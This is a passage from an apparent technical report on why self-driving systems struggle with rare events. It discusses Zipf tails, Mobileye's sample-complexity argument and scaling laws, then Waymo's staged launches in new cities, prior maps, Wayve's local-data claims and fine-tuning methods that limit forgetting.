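Real tails probably lie between these extremes. Zipf's law is a common mathematical model of them. If kinds of event are ranked from most common to rarest, the kind at rank i has a probability proportional to i^(−β), where β is greater than 1. The tail is heavier when β is closer to 1. Zou and colleagues showed that if a model learns each kind from a single sighting, the share of events it has yet to learn after D observations is proportional to D^(−(β−1)/β). Reducing that share tenfold takes 100 times as many observations if β is 2, and 100,000 times as many if β is 1.25.

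There is some evidence of heavy tails in driving. In *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that a formula of this general type fits the random variation in how both people and self-driving cars drive, including its rare extremes. However, they studied variation in driving behaviour rather than how often different kinds of event occur, so their result does not give a value of β for the calculation above.

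### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng think the emphasis on the shape of the tail is misplaced. In the 2024 version of their paper, they argue that the main difficulty is that dangerous situations are rare and involve a vast number of variables, such as weather, road layout and the behaviour of everyone nearby. This combination, which they call the "curse of rarity", would exist even if there were only one kind of dangerous situation. They are explaining why even a kind already in the data is hard to learn, whereas Koopman is concerned with how many kinds there are to find.

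Their explanation starts with how a neural network trains. At each step, the training software takes a small batch of examples and estimates the gradient, the direction in which to adjust the network's weights to improve its performance. If only one example in 10,000 contains anything dangerous, most batches contain no dangerous examples, and the estimate then consists almost entirely of random variation from ordinary driving.

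Liu and Feng compare a gradient estimate that uses every example with one that ignores the contribution of ordinary examples. They assume that the contributions of ordinary examples cancel out on average and that the typical size of an example's contribution does not depend on whether it is dangerous. Under those assumptions, the variance of the first estimate is at least 1/p times that of the second, where p is the probability of a dangerous example. If one example in 10,000 is dangerous, the variance is at least 10,000 times as large. They describe this ratio as growing exponentially with rarity because they measure rarity by the number of zeros in 1/p.

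Engineers have methods for training on unbalanced data, such as giving more weight to rare classes of object. According to Liu and Feng, these methods usually handle imbalances below about 1,000 to 1, but imbalances in safety-critical perception often exceed a million to 1. The problem also gets worse as a system becomes safer, because it gets into fewer dangerous situations it could learn from.

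They propose training on more data from rare events, building models that generalise and reason better, and preventing dangerous situations, for example with defensive driving or roadside sensors. They support the case for better generalisation by noting that people typically learn to drive in less than a hundred hours.

### Mobileye's estimate of how many sightings a model needs

*Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) makes a related argument that leads to a formula for the number of sightings needed. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua both work at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems. They argue that the combination of rare cases and ambiguity in common ones makes learning slow. In ordinary driving, several actions are often equally correct. A driver behind a slow truck may overtake or wait, and a recording contains only the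 choice the driver made.

Their mathematical example is a small neural network with one hidden layer. Nine-tenths of its training examples are versions of one common scene with two equally correct answers, and each is labelled with one of the two at random. The remaining tenth is made up of many different rare examples, each with one fixed answer. The network trains by stochastic gradient descent, adjusting its weights after every example.

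Let p be the probability that a training example is one particular rare case, T the number of examples the network trains on, and d the number of dimensions of the input. The derivation then has four steps:

1. The rare case appears about pT times. Each appearance pushes the relevant weights in the same, correct direction, so the total push, or signal, is proportional to pT.
2. Each common example also pushes the weights, but at random one way or the other, because its recorded answer is random. Random pushes partly cancel, and after T of them the typical drift is proportional to √T. Only about 1/√d of each push acts in the direction that matters for the rare case, so the noise in that direction is about √(T/d).
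3. The ratio of signal to noise is pT divided by √(T/d), which equals p√(Td).
4. The network learns the rare case reliably only when this ratio reaches about 1. That requires T to be of the order of 1/(d·p²).

Multiplying T by p gives the number of sightings needed, 1/(d·p), which grows as the case gets rarer. A rare case therefore takes more examples to learn for two reasons, because it turns up less often and because the network needs more sightings of it. The next table uses d = 1,000 and, for comparison, includes the number of examples that gives a 95% chance of one sighting.

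| Probability of the case, p | Training examples needed, 1/(d·p²) | Sightings needed, 1/(d·p) | Examples for a 95% chance of one sighting, 3/p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 100,000 | 10 | 30,000 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 10 million | 100 | 300,000 |

The situations in Waymo's WOD-E2E dataset each make up less than 0.03% of daily driving, which is rare enough to include cases like those in the first row. The derivation omits constant factors, so the figure of 10 sightings could be 1 or 1,000, and only the comparison between rows is meaningful. A case that is ten times rarer needs ten times as many sightings and a hundred times as much training data. For cases more common than 1 in d, the formula gives less than one sighting, which is impossible, so the real limit is the wait for a first sighting.

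Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua extend the result from one case to a whole Zipf tail. Suppose the network has learned every kind of case down to rank i and fails on all the rest. Its error ε is then the total probability of the remaining kinds, which is proportional to i^(1−β). The rarest kind it has learned has a probability proportional to i^(−β), or equivalently to ε^(β/(β−1)). Putting that probability into the formula for T shows that the error falls in proportion to T^(−(β−1)/(2β)). If β is 2, the exponent is −1/4 and halving the error takes 16 times as much data. If β is 1.25, the exponent is −1/10 and halving the error takes 1,024 times as much.

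The exponent is exactly half the one Zou and colleagues got by assuming that one sighting is enough. They also showed that their exponent stays the same if every kind of case needs some fixed number of sightings, whether 5 or 500. The slower progress in the Mobileye result therefore comes entirely from the claim that rarer cases need more sightings.

### Weak points in the derivation

That claim depends on ambiguity in the common scenes. If every common scene had a single right answer, a network that had mastered them would have almost nothing left to correct on them, and the noise would fade. The argument therefore applies best to an end-to-end model that only imitates drivers, and less well to a perception system trained on labelled objects, where the answer is usually clear. In a companion piece, *Driving The Long Tail*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) themselves recommend labels for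 objects and maps to reduce ambiguity.

A more serious weakness is that the rare cases in the example can each have an arbitrary, even random, answer, so learning one doesn't help the network with the next. Road hazards do share features, and a model that brakes for dogs and deer has learned something useful for goats. Ten German scenes helped the American car detector so much because it had already learned most of what there was to learn about cars. The formula therefore probably overstates the number of sightings needed for a case that resembles something familiar. It may be more accurate for a case whose correct response contradicts everything else in the training data, such as the position for a hook turn.

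The network in the example is also far simpler than a real one. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua conjecture that deeper networks would do even worse because noise would build up from layer to layer. But larger networks could just as well be better at reusing what they have learned from common scenes. The derivation also does not cover training methods that adjust the step size separately for each weight, which developers commonly use.

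Mobileye published both pieces as opinion on the same day. The companion piece promotes Meteor, the company's own tool for finding and generating rare scenes, as better than collecting ever more data. This commercial interest is a reason to check the evidence that supposedly confirms the mathematics, though it does not make the mathematics wrong.

### How slowly error falls in practice

That evidence comes from scaling laws, formulas fitted to measurements of how a model's error falls as its training data, size or computing power grows. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua write that in the "Chinchilla law" for language models, error falls as T^(−α), where T is the amount of training data and α is below 0.1. At α = 0.1, cutting the error from 1% to 0.01% would take 100^10, or 10²⁰, times as much data.

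The Chinchilla paper itself has different numbers. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models and fitted this formula to their loss, the measure of error that training reduces:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

N is the number of weights in the model and D is the number of words or word fragments in its training data. The constant 1.69 is the irreducible loss, which remains however large N and D become because nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty. The rest of the loss falls as N and D grow, with exponents of 0.34 and 0.28 respectively, about three times Mobileye's figure. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the fit from partly reconstructed data, questioned its confidence intervals, so the second decimal place is not very reliable.

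An earlier paper, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), did report exponents below 0.1. They were 0.076 for model size, 0.095 for data and 0.050 for computing power. Its formulas have no constant for irreducible loss, which can make a large difference to the exponent. In the formula by Hoffmann and colleagues, if the model is so large that its size no longer matters, increasing the data from 10 billion to 100 billion word fragments almost halves the reducible part of the loss, from 0.65 to 0.34. The total loss falls only from 2.34 to 2.03. Fitting a formula without a constant to those two totals would give an exponent of about 0.06.

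Mobileye's calculation is about reducing an error from 1% to 0.01%, which is possible only if the error can approach zero, so it should use the exponent for reducible loss. The table shows how much the choice of exponent matters.

| Exponent for data | Source of the exponent | Data needed for a hundredfold reduction | Data needed for a ten-thousandfold reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua | 10²⁰ times | 10⁴⁰ times |
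| 0.28 | Hoffmann and colleagues | about 10⁷ times | about 2 × 10¹⁴ times |

The correction removes thirteen zeros from the hundredfold figure, but that leaves ten million times as much data, which is still more than any company could collect. The practical conclusion therefore holds in a weaker form. More data of the same kind helps, but it is a prohibitively expensive way to reduce very rare errors.

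Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*, measured exponents between 0.07 and 0.35 in four other tasks: translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. Better model designs lowered the error but did not change the exponent. Most earlier theory had predicted 0.5 or 1, so Mobileye is right that learning is slower than classical theory predicts, although 0.1 is near the slow end of the measured range.

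Even a measured exponent of 0.1 would not confirm the derivation. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua get 0.1 by setting β to 1.25, but they did not measure β for driving, and the same formula gives 0.28 when β is 2.27. Zipf tails also may not determine the exponents of language models at all. *Learning curves theory of hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* found, with artificial data, that a Zipf distribution controls the exponent when a model classifies items but has no effect on it when the model predicts the next word. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) accurately predicted exponents from other properties of text, such as how quickly the statistical link between two words weakens with the distance between them.

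### A scaling study with driving data

The best direct evidence from driving comes from Waymo. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) used 447,000 hours (5.6 million miles) of driving by Waymo's human safety drivers. They trained 84 models with between 900,000 and 118 million weights. Each model received the positions of lanes, traffic lights and road users over five seconds and predicted how eight of those road users would move over the next eleven seconds.

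The loss fell smoothly as computing power increased, as long as model size and data grew together. A power law with an added constant fitted the results much better than one without. Baniodeh and colleagues think the constant probably reflects the limited size of the dataset, overlap between examples and the simplified description of each scene, though it might instead reflect the true unpredictability of traffic.

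They then gave the models a route and tested them in 30-second closed-loop simulations. A run counted as a failure if the car caused a collision, or made much more or much less progress than the human driver. The number of failures also fell as training compute increased. This is encouraging because earlier studies often found that better open-loop results did not carry over to closed-loop driving. But Baniodeh and colleagues caution that their range of compute is too narrow to establish that failures follow a power law.

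For the same amount of computing power, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model and needed far more training examples. One suggested reason is that uneventful scenes, such as driving straight ahead, dominate the data, so training takes a great many examples to cover enough of the less common ones.

The study does not contradict Mobileye's argument, because it measures average performance and has no separate results for rare and common cases. As with crash rates per mile, a good average can hide repeated failure in one kind of situation. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give the example of a fallen motorcyclist lying in the road facing oncoming traffic. If that scene makes up one example in 100,000, a model that always fails in it has an error rate only 0.001 percentage points higher than a model that never does. Correcting the failure would barely reduce the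 average error in training, and a test of average performance is unlikely to reveal it.

Even this dataset can contain only a few of the rarest events. By the sighting formula, if an event happens once in 10 million miles, a random sample of 5.6 million miles has a 57% chance of containing no instance. Baniodeh and colleagues filtered their recordings for interesting and diverse scenes, which improves the odds, but only for events that the cars met.

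Baniodeh and colleagues also trained models only on the movements of other road users, then tested how well they predicted the path of the Waymo car itself. Ten miles of watching others were worth two to three miles of demonstrations by Waymo's own drivers. A survey car in a new city might therefore collect useful training data from local drivers as well as from its own driver. However, Waymo's cars made all the recordings, so the other road users were always near one, in the same places and conditions. Data from an unrelated source could be worth less.

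### Showing the same case more often

If rare cases get lost among common ones, developers can show them more often during training. This requires no new recordings, since developers can copy the rare examples or sample them with a higher probability.

The Mobileye formula suggests that raising a rare case's share of the training data works very well. When d is 1,000, a case with a natural probability of 10⁻⁵ needs 10 million training examples. If the developer raises its share of the training data to 10⁻⁴, only 100,000 are needed, and the network has to see the case 10 times instead of 100. There is also some evidence from driving. Baniodeh and colleagues describe a 2024 study by a different Zheng and colleagues, with 30,000 hours of driving in 23 kinds of scenario, in which a larger share of long-tail scenes led to significant gains.

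But the formula treats a repeat as equal to a new sighting, because each rare case in the mathematical example is identical every time it appears. On a real road, no two fallen motorcyclists look the same. If a company has only three recordings, all made in daylight on dry roads, and shows each one to the model a thousand times, the model may learn to recognise a red jacket or a particular junction instead of a fallen motorcyclist, much as the models in the previous section memorised streets. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also note in *Driving The Long Tail* that a training set may not contain enough variations of a rare scenario, and that a method which concentrates on failures will also concentrate on mislabelled examples.

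Heavy repetition in training also makes ordinary driving worse. If one training scene in ten shows a fallen rider, the model may start mistaking shadows or bin bags for fallen riders and braking for no reason.

A dataset can be less varied than its number of examples suggests. The Waymo study cut each 30-second recording into about nine overlapping training examples, so nine examples of a fallen rider could all come from the same accident.

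The number of different sightings depends on how far the cars drive, and the formula from the beginning of this section applies again. Suppose that the fallen rider comes in 20 equally likely varieties, such as by night, in rain or half hidden by the motorcycle. After three separate sightings, any given variety has an 86% chance of still being missing from the data. The chance falls to 60% after ten sightings and to about 5% after 60. If such accidents occur once in a million miles, 60 sightings require about 60 million miles, which a fleet of 4,000 cars covers in five months and a fleet of 50 in 33 years.

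## Preparing to drive in a new city

A company with 50 cars in a new city would need about 33 years to see 60 fallen motorcyclists, which is too long to wait before opening a service. It can instead prepare for what is common in that city and withdraw human supervision in stages. Waymo follows nearly the same order in every city. It chooses the streets, maps them, drives them with a person at the wheel, carries employees with nobody at the wheel, and then opens the service to the public.

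Waymo describes this approach in *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025). Its engineers compare the system's driving in the new city with an established baseline, look for local peculiarities and refine the software where necessary. Waymo says these peculiarities are "becoming fewer with every city", but gives no count of them.

### Where Waymo operates in late 2026

In early December 2026, Waymo served 15 US markets and provided more than 500,000 paid rides a week, according to Infobae's *Waymo permitirá que adolescentes de 13 a 17 años viajen solos* (2026). The markets were Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, San Diego, Las Vegas, Denver, Austin, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio, Nashville, Atlanta, Miami, Orlando and Tampa. Denver, San Diego and Tampa opened in early September (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Las Vegas followed on 14 September,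 at first only around the Strip (Chen, 2026, *Waymo's robotaxis are now available in Las Vegas*).

Waymo usually starts in a small part of a city and expands later. Its first service areas covered about 60 square miles in Nashville and 50 in San Diego, according to UA.News' *Waymo to expand US robotaxi areas by nearly 250 square miles*. By November, its Bay Area service had grown to 350 square miles, according to KALW's *Waymo expands service in South Bay* (2026).

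Waymo offered the public freeway rides in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin until 11 November, when the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned its driverless cars from the state's freeways. Waymo then suspended freeway rides everywhere else too, without saying for how long, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026).

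### From the first visit to the first passengers

The company first has to choose an operational design domain, and it may send a few cars to the city before deciding. Government Technology described an early round of visits to San Diego, Las Vegas and other cities, where people drove fewer than 10 cars per city. Such visits give the company an impression of the roads, traffic and climate. It can then start in districts that suit its system and leave out harder places, such as freeways and airports.

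But an hour of heavy rain can put a street outside the domain even though it is still within the boundary on the map, and the car has to notice the change. In May 2026 Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026).

The next step is mapping. When Waymo began mapping New York in 2021, it used five minivans, mostly in Manhattan south of Central Park. People drove them manually and only during the day, with two staff in each vehicle, The Robot Report wrote. A survey like this can record lanes, signs and crosswalks, but it reveals little about traffic at night and cannot include lane closures from construction that starts next month.

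A company also has to learn a city's local rules and oddities, with help from the city and its emergency services. Before removing the drivers from its cars in Detroit, Waymo adapted its software to local lighting and traffic safety arrangements and consulted local officials, according to *Waymo begins fully autonomous testing in Detroit, other northern cities* (2026). Officials can tell a company about a parade route or a fire station's driveway that its cars might otherwise take months to discover. They are less likely to mention customs that locals take for granted, such as the Pittsburgh left.

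A company can also know a traffic rule and still have cars that break it. Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses in Austin, even though the duty to stop for them was public knowledge.

Waymo combines mapping with manual driving, which produces recordings of local traffic. Engineers can run the software on these recordings and compare its planned path with the human driver's. This is an open-loop test, meaning that the software's plans don't affect what happens in the recording, so it can't show how people would react to a self-driving car. For example, it can't show how an oncoming driver who expects to turn first would respond if the software were driving.

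Once the system starts driving, a safety driver, whom Waymo calls an "autonomous specialist", sits ready to take over. Each takeover may reveal a weakness, but engineers have to simulate what the car would have done without it. According to Waymo (2022), its cars drove more than 2.7 million miles with safety drivers in San Francisco in 2021, after simulations and tests on closed courses. By the sighting formula, that distance gives a 95% chance of encountering an event that happens on average once every 900,000 miles, but the cars could easily have missed rarer events.

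Time spent in a new city matters as well as distance driven there. According to Westword's *No-mo drivers* (2026), Waymo's cars still had people at the wheel in July 2026, after ten months in Denver. The company had planned to open there early that year. The delay is understandable given Denver's snowy winters, and Waymo had gone there partly to test its cars in snow. Still, it removed the drivers only in summer, so it carried its first public passengers in Denver before its cars had spent a winter there without drivers.

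Employees are the first to ride without a safety driver. *Waymo is starting robotaxi service in San Diego* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported that Waymo had tested there with safety drivers since earlier in the year and would next carry employees, before the public. From these rides, the company learns whether the car can pick people up, get out of trouble and obtain remote assistance with no one at the wheel to correct mistakes. But employees are a small and unusually patient group, and they know what the car can do.

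This stage was short in San Diego, where Waymo announced it on 8 July and admitted the first public riders less than two months later. In August, *Like it or not, Waymo is ready to fully launch* (Aere, 2026) reported that the company had received its final approval.

Public service begins with people from a waiting list. Waymo says it carried nearly 150,000 of them in Dallas between February and August 2026, before it opened the service to everyone. In San Diego and Tampa, it opened the service to anyone with the app only about six weeks after inviting the first riders (Waymo, *From the road*, 2026).

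A larger fleet causes problems that cannot be found by testing a handful of cars. Westword reports that dozens of Waymo cars once jammed a parking lot and disturbed residents by honking at one another. During San Francisco's Fourth of July celebrations in 2026, several cars sat in traffic until their batteries ran out, according to Hindustan Times' *Waymo to roll out driverless vehicles in 4 new US cities*.

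Public service also provides enough miles to begin comparing crash rates. Waymo reports 5.4 million driverless miles in Atlanta without a crash that caused serious or fatal injuries. Human drivers would have had about 1.2 such crashes over that distance. This is limited evidence that Waymo's cars are safer, because a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had a 30% chance of the same record. Less severe crashes are more common, so Waymo's figures for them are more informative. It reports 86% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, a statistically significant difference.

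Freeways are the last roads to open to passengers in a new city. In August, Waymo called driverless testing on Dallas freeways the final step before it could offer those routes to passengers. Waymo still had serious failures in cities where it had completed that step. It paused freeway rides in May, recalled about 3,800 cars in June and resumed in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). On 5 November, three of its cars drove into a construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco.

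This happened in the Bay Area, where Waymo had been testing since 2009, so a lack of local experience is unlikely to be the cause. The stages of entering a city are designed to find what is different about that city. They are less suited to finding a weakness the system has everywhere, because the comparison with a baseline may show that it drives as well there as at home.

### Driving with a prior map or without one

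A prior map gives a self-driving car local knowledge that it would otherwise lack on its first day of service in a new city. The map can show that there is a stop sign behind a parked truck, or which lane turns left beyond the next bend. The car also uses the map to find its own position by matching what its sensors detect against mapped landmarks, because satellite positioning can be wrong by several metres between tall buildings.

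Keeping the map current takes continuous work. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a service area has 2,000 miles of road and something important changes on each mile once every two years. That makes 1,000 changes a year, or nearly three a day. If the company corrects the map a week after each change, about 19 places are wrong at any moment. Correcting it within a day would reduce this to about three, but the company would have to check every street much more often. A weekly update would also come too late for a lane closure that lasts one night.

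If the software gives an outdated map more weight than the sensors, the car may drive into a closed lane. If it gives the map too little weight, the car may follow faded old lane lines even though the map is correct. The DMV gave no technical cause for the November incidents, so they do not show that an outdated map caused them. A car with no map would also have had to recognise the closure.

A map-free system has to work out lanes, signs and right of way as it drives. An outdated map can't mislead it, but it can miss a sign behind a tree or misread a junction with worn markings, and it may repeat the mistake on every visit. The maps SparseDrive builds as it drives were less than half as accurate on unfamiliar streets as on familiar ones. What a model has memorised about familiar streets can also go out of date, as a map can.

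The companies' choices partly reflect what they sell. Waymo runs its own taxis in a limited number of places. Waymo (2020) said that detailed maps help it open new locations, and the company stressed in *How we’ve built the World’s Most Experienced Urban Driver* (2021) that any fully autonomous system needs to know where it is. Its cars now drive more than 4 million miles a week, so they probably pass most busy streets in their service areas often enough to detect changes, but maps of quiet streets are harder to keep current.

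Mobileye, which supplies technology to automakers, also uses maps. Cars that drivers already own send it short summaries of what their cameras detect, and Mobileye combines these into a map, so it doesn't rely on special survey vehicles. Mobileye argues that this makes updates cheap and also captures how people drive on each road, such as the path they take through an unmarked junction. The approach is weaker for a cold start on roads that few of those cars use.

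Tesla wants its system to work wherever its customers drive. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, has argued since at least 2019 that relying on high-precision maps makes a system brittle, because it fails when the road changes. Tesla's cars use ordinary navigation maps to choose a route but depend on their cameras to find the lanes.

Wayve, a London company that licenses an end-to-end model to automakers, has a similar reason to avoid high-definition maps, since it wants its system to work around the world. The system does not rely on these maps or on location-specific engineering, according to the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan. If it did need maps, an automaker that sells cars in dozens of countries would have to pay for maps of places where it has few customers.

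These reasons don't show which approach is safer. A company can afford a detailed map of 50 square miles of San Diego far more easily than one of every road in Europe, whether or not the map makes driving safer. During the first weeks in a limited area, though, a map has a clear advantage because it supplies facts about the streets that a car without one would have to get right at first sight.

### How much local data Wayve has needed

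In March 2025 Wayve announced that 500 hours of US driving data, collected over eight weeks, had brought its British-trained system close to its performance in the UK. *Wayve's latest data makes the case for generalizable AI driving* (James, 2025) reported that the announcement covered city streets and highways. Wayve described the result as "approaching our UK performance benchmark", while UKTN (2025) reported that the performance was equivalent, which is a stronger claim.

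According to EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI*, Wayve first tried its system in the United States with no training on right-hand traffic, and it performed worse than in Britain. Performance improved fivefold after the system was trained on 100 hours of US data. A further 400 hours "led to a 40X improvement".

It is unclear whether the 40-fold gain is measured from the untrained system or from the system with 100 hours of training. It is safer to assume the untrained system is the baseline, which makes the total gain 40-fold rather than 200-fold. The last 400 hours would then have improved performance eightfold.

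It is also unclear what Wayve measured. EV Magazine mentions pass rates in tests of particular skills, such as four-way stops, but a pass rate cannot rise 40-fold unless it starts at 2.5% or lower. The figure may instead refer to the distance driven between errors or between interventions by the safety driver. Without the definition and the starting value, readers cannot tell whether a 40-fold gain produced a good driver or only a mediocre one. People supervised the cars throughout, and no outside organisation checked the figures.

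Wayve then took the system to Germany, where it performed three times as well with no German training data as it had at first in the United States. Wayve credits the variety of its data, but part of the gain could simply come from the system's earlier training on US roads, since Germans also drive on the right. If Wayve used the same measure in both countries, the system still did worse in Germany than it had in the United States once 100 hours of local data had improved its performance fivefold.

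Moving to a different vehicle also required new data. Wayve reported an eightfold improvement after 100 hours of driving in a new type of car. Cameras in new positions change the model's input for every scene, so a company that brings a new vehicle to a new city has to handle two kinds of domain shift, one from the vehicle and one from the city.

Wayve also reported that performance in Japan doubled within a month with only 1% of the data collected locally, according to EVMagz. Later improvements reached 275% in Japan but also 150% in Britain, so much of the Japanese gain may have come from a better model overall. A small percentage of local data also doesn't necessarily mean little local driving, because 1% of a very large dataset can be many hours.

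Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world* reports that one of Wayve's early models needed less than 40 hours of data to drive around a block in Cambridge. Twelve times as much data was later enough for a whole country because the system had already learned most of what driving involves.

### The tour of 500 cities

Wayve set out in 2025 to use one model to drive in 500 cities without retraining it for any of them. By early 2026 it had driven in more than 500, across Europe, North America and Japan, according to the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan. The company calls this zero-shot driving, meaning that it did not fine-tune the model for a city before driving there. This definition allows the training data to include driving from that city.

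Wayve's *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) reports how much data Wayve already had from the first 90 cities of the 500-city tour. Only 14% of them, or about 13 cities, were absent from the training data. Another 47% had sparse data from automakers or other fleets. Wayve's own test cars had never driven in 62%. If the 14% held for the whole tour, about 70 cities would have been absent from the training data, but the later legs may have had a different mix.

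A city where a company has no data can still resemble places where it does. Wayve gives Varese in Italy and Minato in Japan as examples of such cities. Minato is presumably the ward in central Tokyo, and Wayve's fleet had collected data elsewhere in Tokyo. Japanese signs, rules and driving habits were therefore already familiar to the model, even if the streets of Minato were new.

The cars drove for more than 10,000 supervised hours in the first 90 cities, an average of about 111 hours per city. Wayve did not report in its announcement how often the people at the wheel had to take over. The tour shows that one model can drive in many places under supervision, which is more than most research models have been shown to do, but it does not show that the model could have driven there alone.

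Wayve's 90 cities in 90 days and Waymo's ten months in Denver measure different things. A supervised car, such as Wayve's, can begin on the first day because a person will correct its mistakes. Waymo was preparing to remove that person, and much of the extra time goes into gathering evidence that it can.

### What 500 hours can contain

At an average of 20 miles per hour, 500 hours of driving is 10,000 miles, somewhat less than a typical American drives in a year. The sighting formula works for hours as well as miles. If an event happens once in 1,000 hours on average, the chance of not seeing it in 500 hours is e^(−0.5), or 61%.

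| How often the event occurs | Expected sightings in 500 hours | Chance of no sighting |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 10 hours | 50 | Almost zero |
| Once in 100 hours | 5 | 0.7% |
| Once in 1,000 hours | 0.5 | 61% |
| Once in 10,000 hours | 0.05 | 95% |

Four-way stops and right turns on red are at least as common as the events in the first row. The data will include many examples of them, in different light and traffic, so the model's average performance will improve quickly. An event from the last row will probably be missing from the data, but this will barely affect the average. A 40-fold improvement is therefore possible without any progress on the rarest local events.

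The season matters too, since 500 hours collected over eight weeks in summer will contain no snow.

Data from elsewhere can fill some of the gaps in local driving data, but not for an event that is both rare and specific to one city, such as an annual procession. A developer is likely to learn about such an event sooner by calling the city's events office than by driving there for 500 hours.

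## Updating the driving model from a few local examples

Training a driving model only on clips of a local feature that it handles badly often makes it worse at everything else. To avoid this, developers can protect the model's old skills during training, or leave the existing weights unchanged and add something to the model.

### Fine-tuning on old and new data together

Let θ stand for all the model's weights and L(new; θ) for its average error on the new clips. Fine-tuning repeats one small step many times:

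θ ← θ − α∇L(new; θ)

Each step moves the weights against the gradient ∇L to reduce the error, and α sets the length of the step. The same weights also control the model's driving in every other scene, but L(new; θ) includes none of those scenes. An update can therefore lower the loss by helping slightly at one junction while ruining the model's driving at roundabouts, a failure known as catastrophic forgetting.

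The usual protection is to include old data in the error that training reduces:

L(θ) = w × L(new; θ) + (1 − w) × L(old; θ)

A step that makes the model much worse at roundabouts now raises the second term, and later steps correct it. Training keeps changes that help with the new clips and do little harm elsewhere. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) argues that a large enough model can learn new material without changing its answers on old material, as long as the loss includes past data. In its experiments, penalising changes in the model's predictions on old data worked best, and ordinary training on old data was only slightly worse.

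*RECALL* (2026) fine-tuned a robot-arm model on recordings of how to recover from mistakes. When trained on the new recordings alone, the model succeeded at 56.4% of the tasks it was supposed to retain and 0.4% of the new tasks. When trained on a mix of old and new recordings, it succeeded at 95.6% and 49.2%, respectively. Without the old recordings, the model failed even at the new tasks, perhaps because a recovery is only part of a task and the model had forgotten the rest. Clips of a difficult junction similarly show little of the ordinary driving that leads up to it.

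A company may also want to keep a model's general style of driving. When Wang and colleagues let their Boston model practise on Singapore's map, they penalised it for abandoning actions to which the original model gave a high probability. This kept it close to human driving while it learned the new roads. However, they applied the penalty to practice scenes in Singapore, so it did not directly protect the model's skill in Boston.

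Some kinds of further training can make a model worse even when the original data is mixed in. In the CoIRL-AD study, Zheng and colleagues trained a model by imitation and then fine-tuned it by reinforcement learning on the same dataset. Its path error rose from 0.66 to 4.22 metres. They attribute this to the learned simulator used in the second stage, which gave over-optimistic forecasts for actions unlike those of human drivers. Training two policies side by side, one with each method, and regularly transferring from the better policy to the worse one avoided the collapse in performance.

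### Training only small added layers

An adapter is a small trainable layer that developers add to a model after freezing its original weights. A common variant, LoRA, adds the product of two thin matrices to a large one. A 1,000 by 1,000 matrix has a million weights, but two thin matrices of 1,000 by 16 and 16 by 1,000 have only 32,000 in total, so training needs less memory and each update takes little space to store.

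Freezing the old weights does not prevent forgetting. The added layer affects the model's output in every scene, so the model loses the behaviour those weights used to produce.

Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) measured this in *ContinualDrive* with two planners, PlanTF and Diffusion Planner, which take the positions of lanes and road users as input. They updated each planner on seven groups of scenes in turn, with 11,282 to 100,000 samples per group, and tested it in 20-second closed-loop simulations. One method stored 512 examples from each completed group and included them in later training with a weight of 0.25. The table gives scores for the main run on a scale from 0 to 1, with higher scores being better.

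| Update method | PlanTF | Diffusion Planner |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.528 | 0.823 |
| All weights, new data only | 0.258 | 0.538 |
| Adapters, new data only | 0.378 | 0.318 |
| Adapters, with stored examples | 0.454 | 0.828 |

Most of the damage from updating Diffusion Planner with adapters came from one group, labelled "stationary". On that group, adapters harmed the planner's other skills about twice as much as training all the weights did. Stored examples prevented nearly all of this damage, except when that group came first, because the method kept no data from the planner's original training and so had nothing stored yet. A company that updates a model for a new city should therefore mix in data from the original training set as well as from recent updates.

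The stored examples protected old skills, but they did not make the planners better. In a larger test of 630 scenes, Diffusion Planner's score fell from 0.851 before the updates with stored examples to 0.820 after them. Planners trained on all seven groups at once did not beat the original planners either. Training on more recordings of human driving does not guarantee better driving, even when the model forgets little.

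Fine-tuning vision-language models on driving data can also erase some of the general knowledge that makes them attractive for rare scenes. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how many noteworthy objects such models mention in 1,000 unusual driving images. After fine-tuning, one model kept 64.3% of its original score when all its weights were trained and 64.6% when only LoRA layers were. LoRA therefore did almost nothing to reduce the forgetting, and it lowered the model's score on questions about traffic from 28.7 to 22.3, while training all the weights raised it to 35.4.

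Mao and colleagues' own method keeps several adapters, chooses among them based on the scene and adds learned prompts. It retained 79.0% and raised the traffic score to 41.0. Models that other teams had fine-tuned on many datasets also tended to retain more than models fine-tuned on one, though the base models differed.

Adapters have a clear advantage for a cold start because a company can keep a separate one for each city and switch it off elsewhere, which restores the original model exactly. Li and colleagues used a single adapter for all groups, so their results are not evidence against this arrangement. The remaining risk is that an adapter makes ordinary driving worse within the new city.

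### Giving rare examples more weight

Developers can multiply the error on each rare example by a weight greater than one instead of adding data. A weight of 20 has the same average effect as showing the example 20 times, so rare examples have more influence on training, which common scenes would otherwise dominate.

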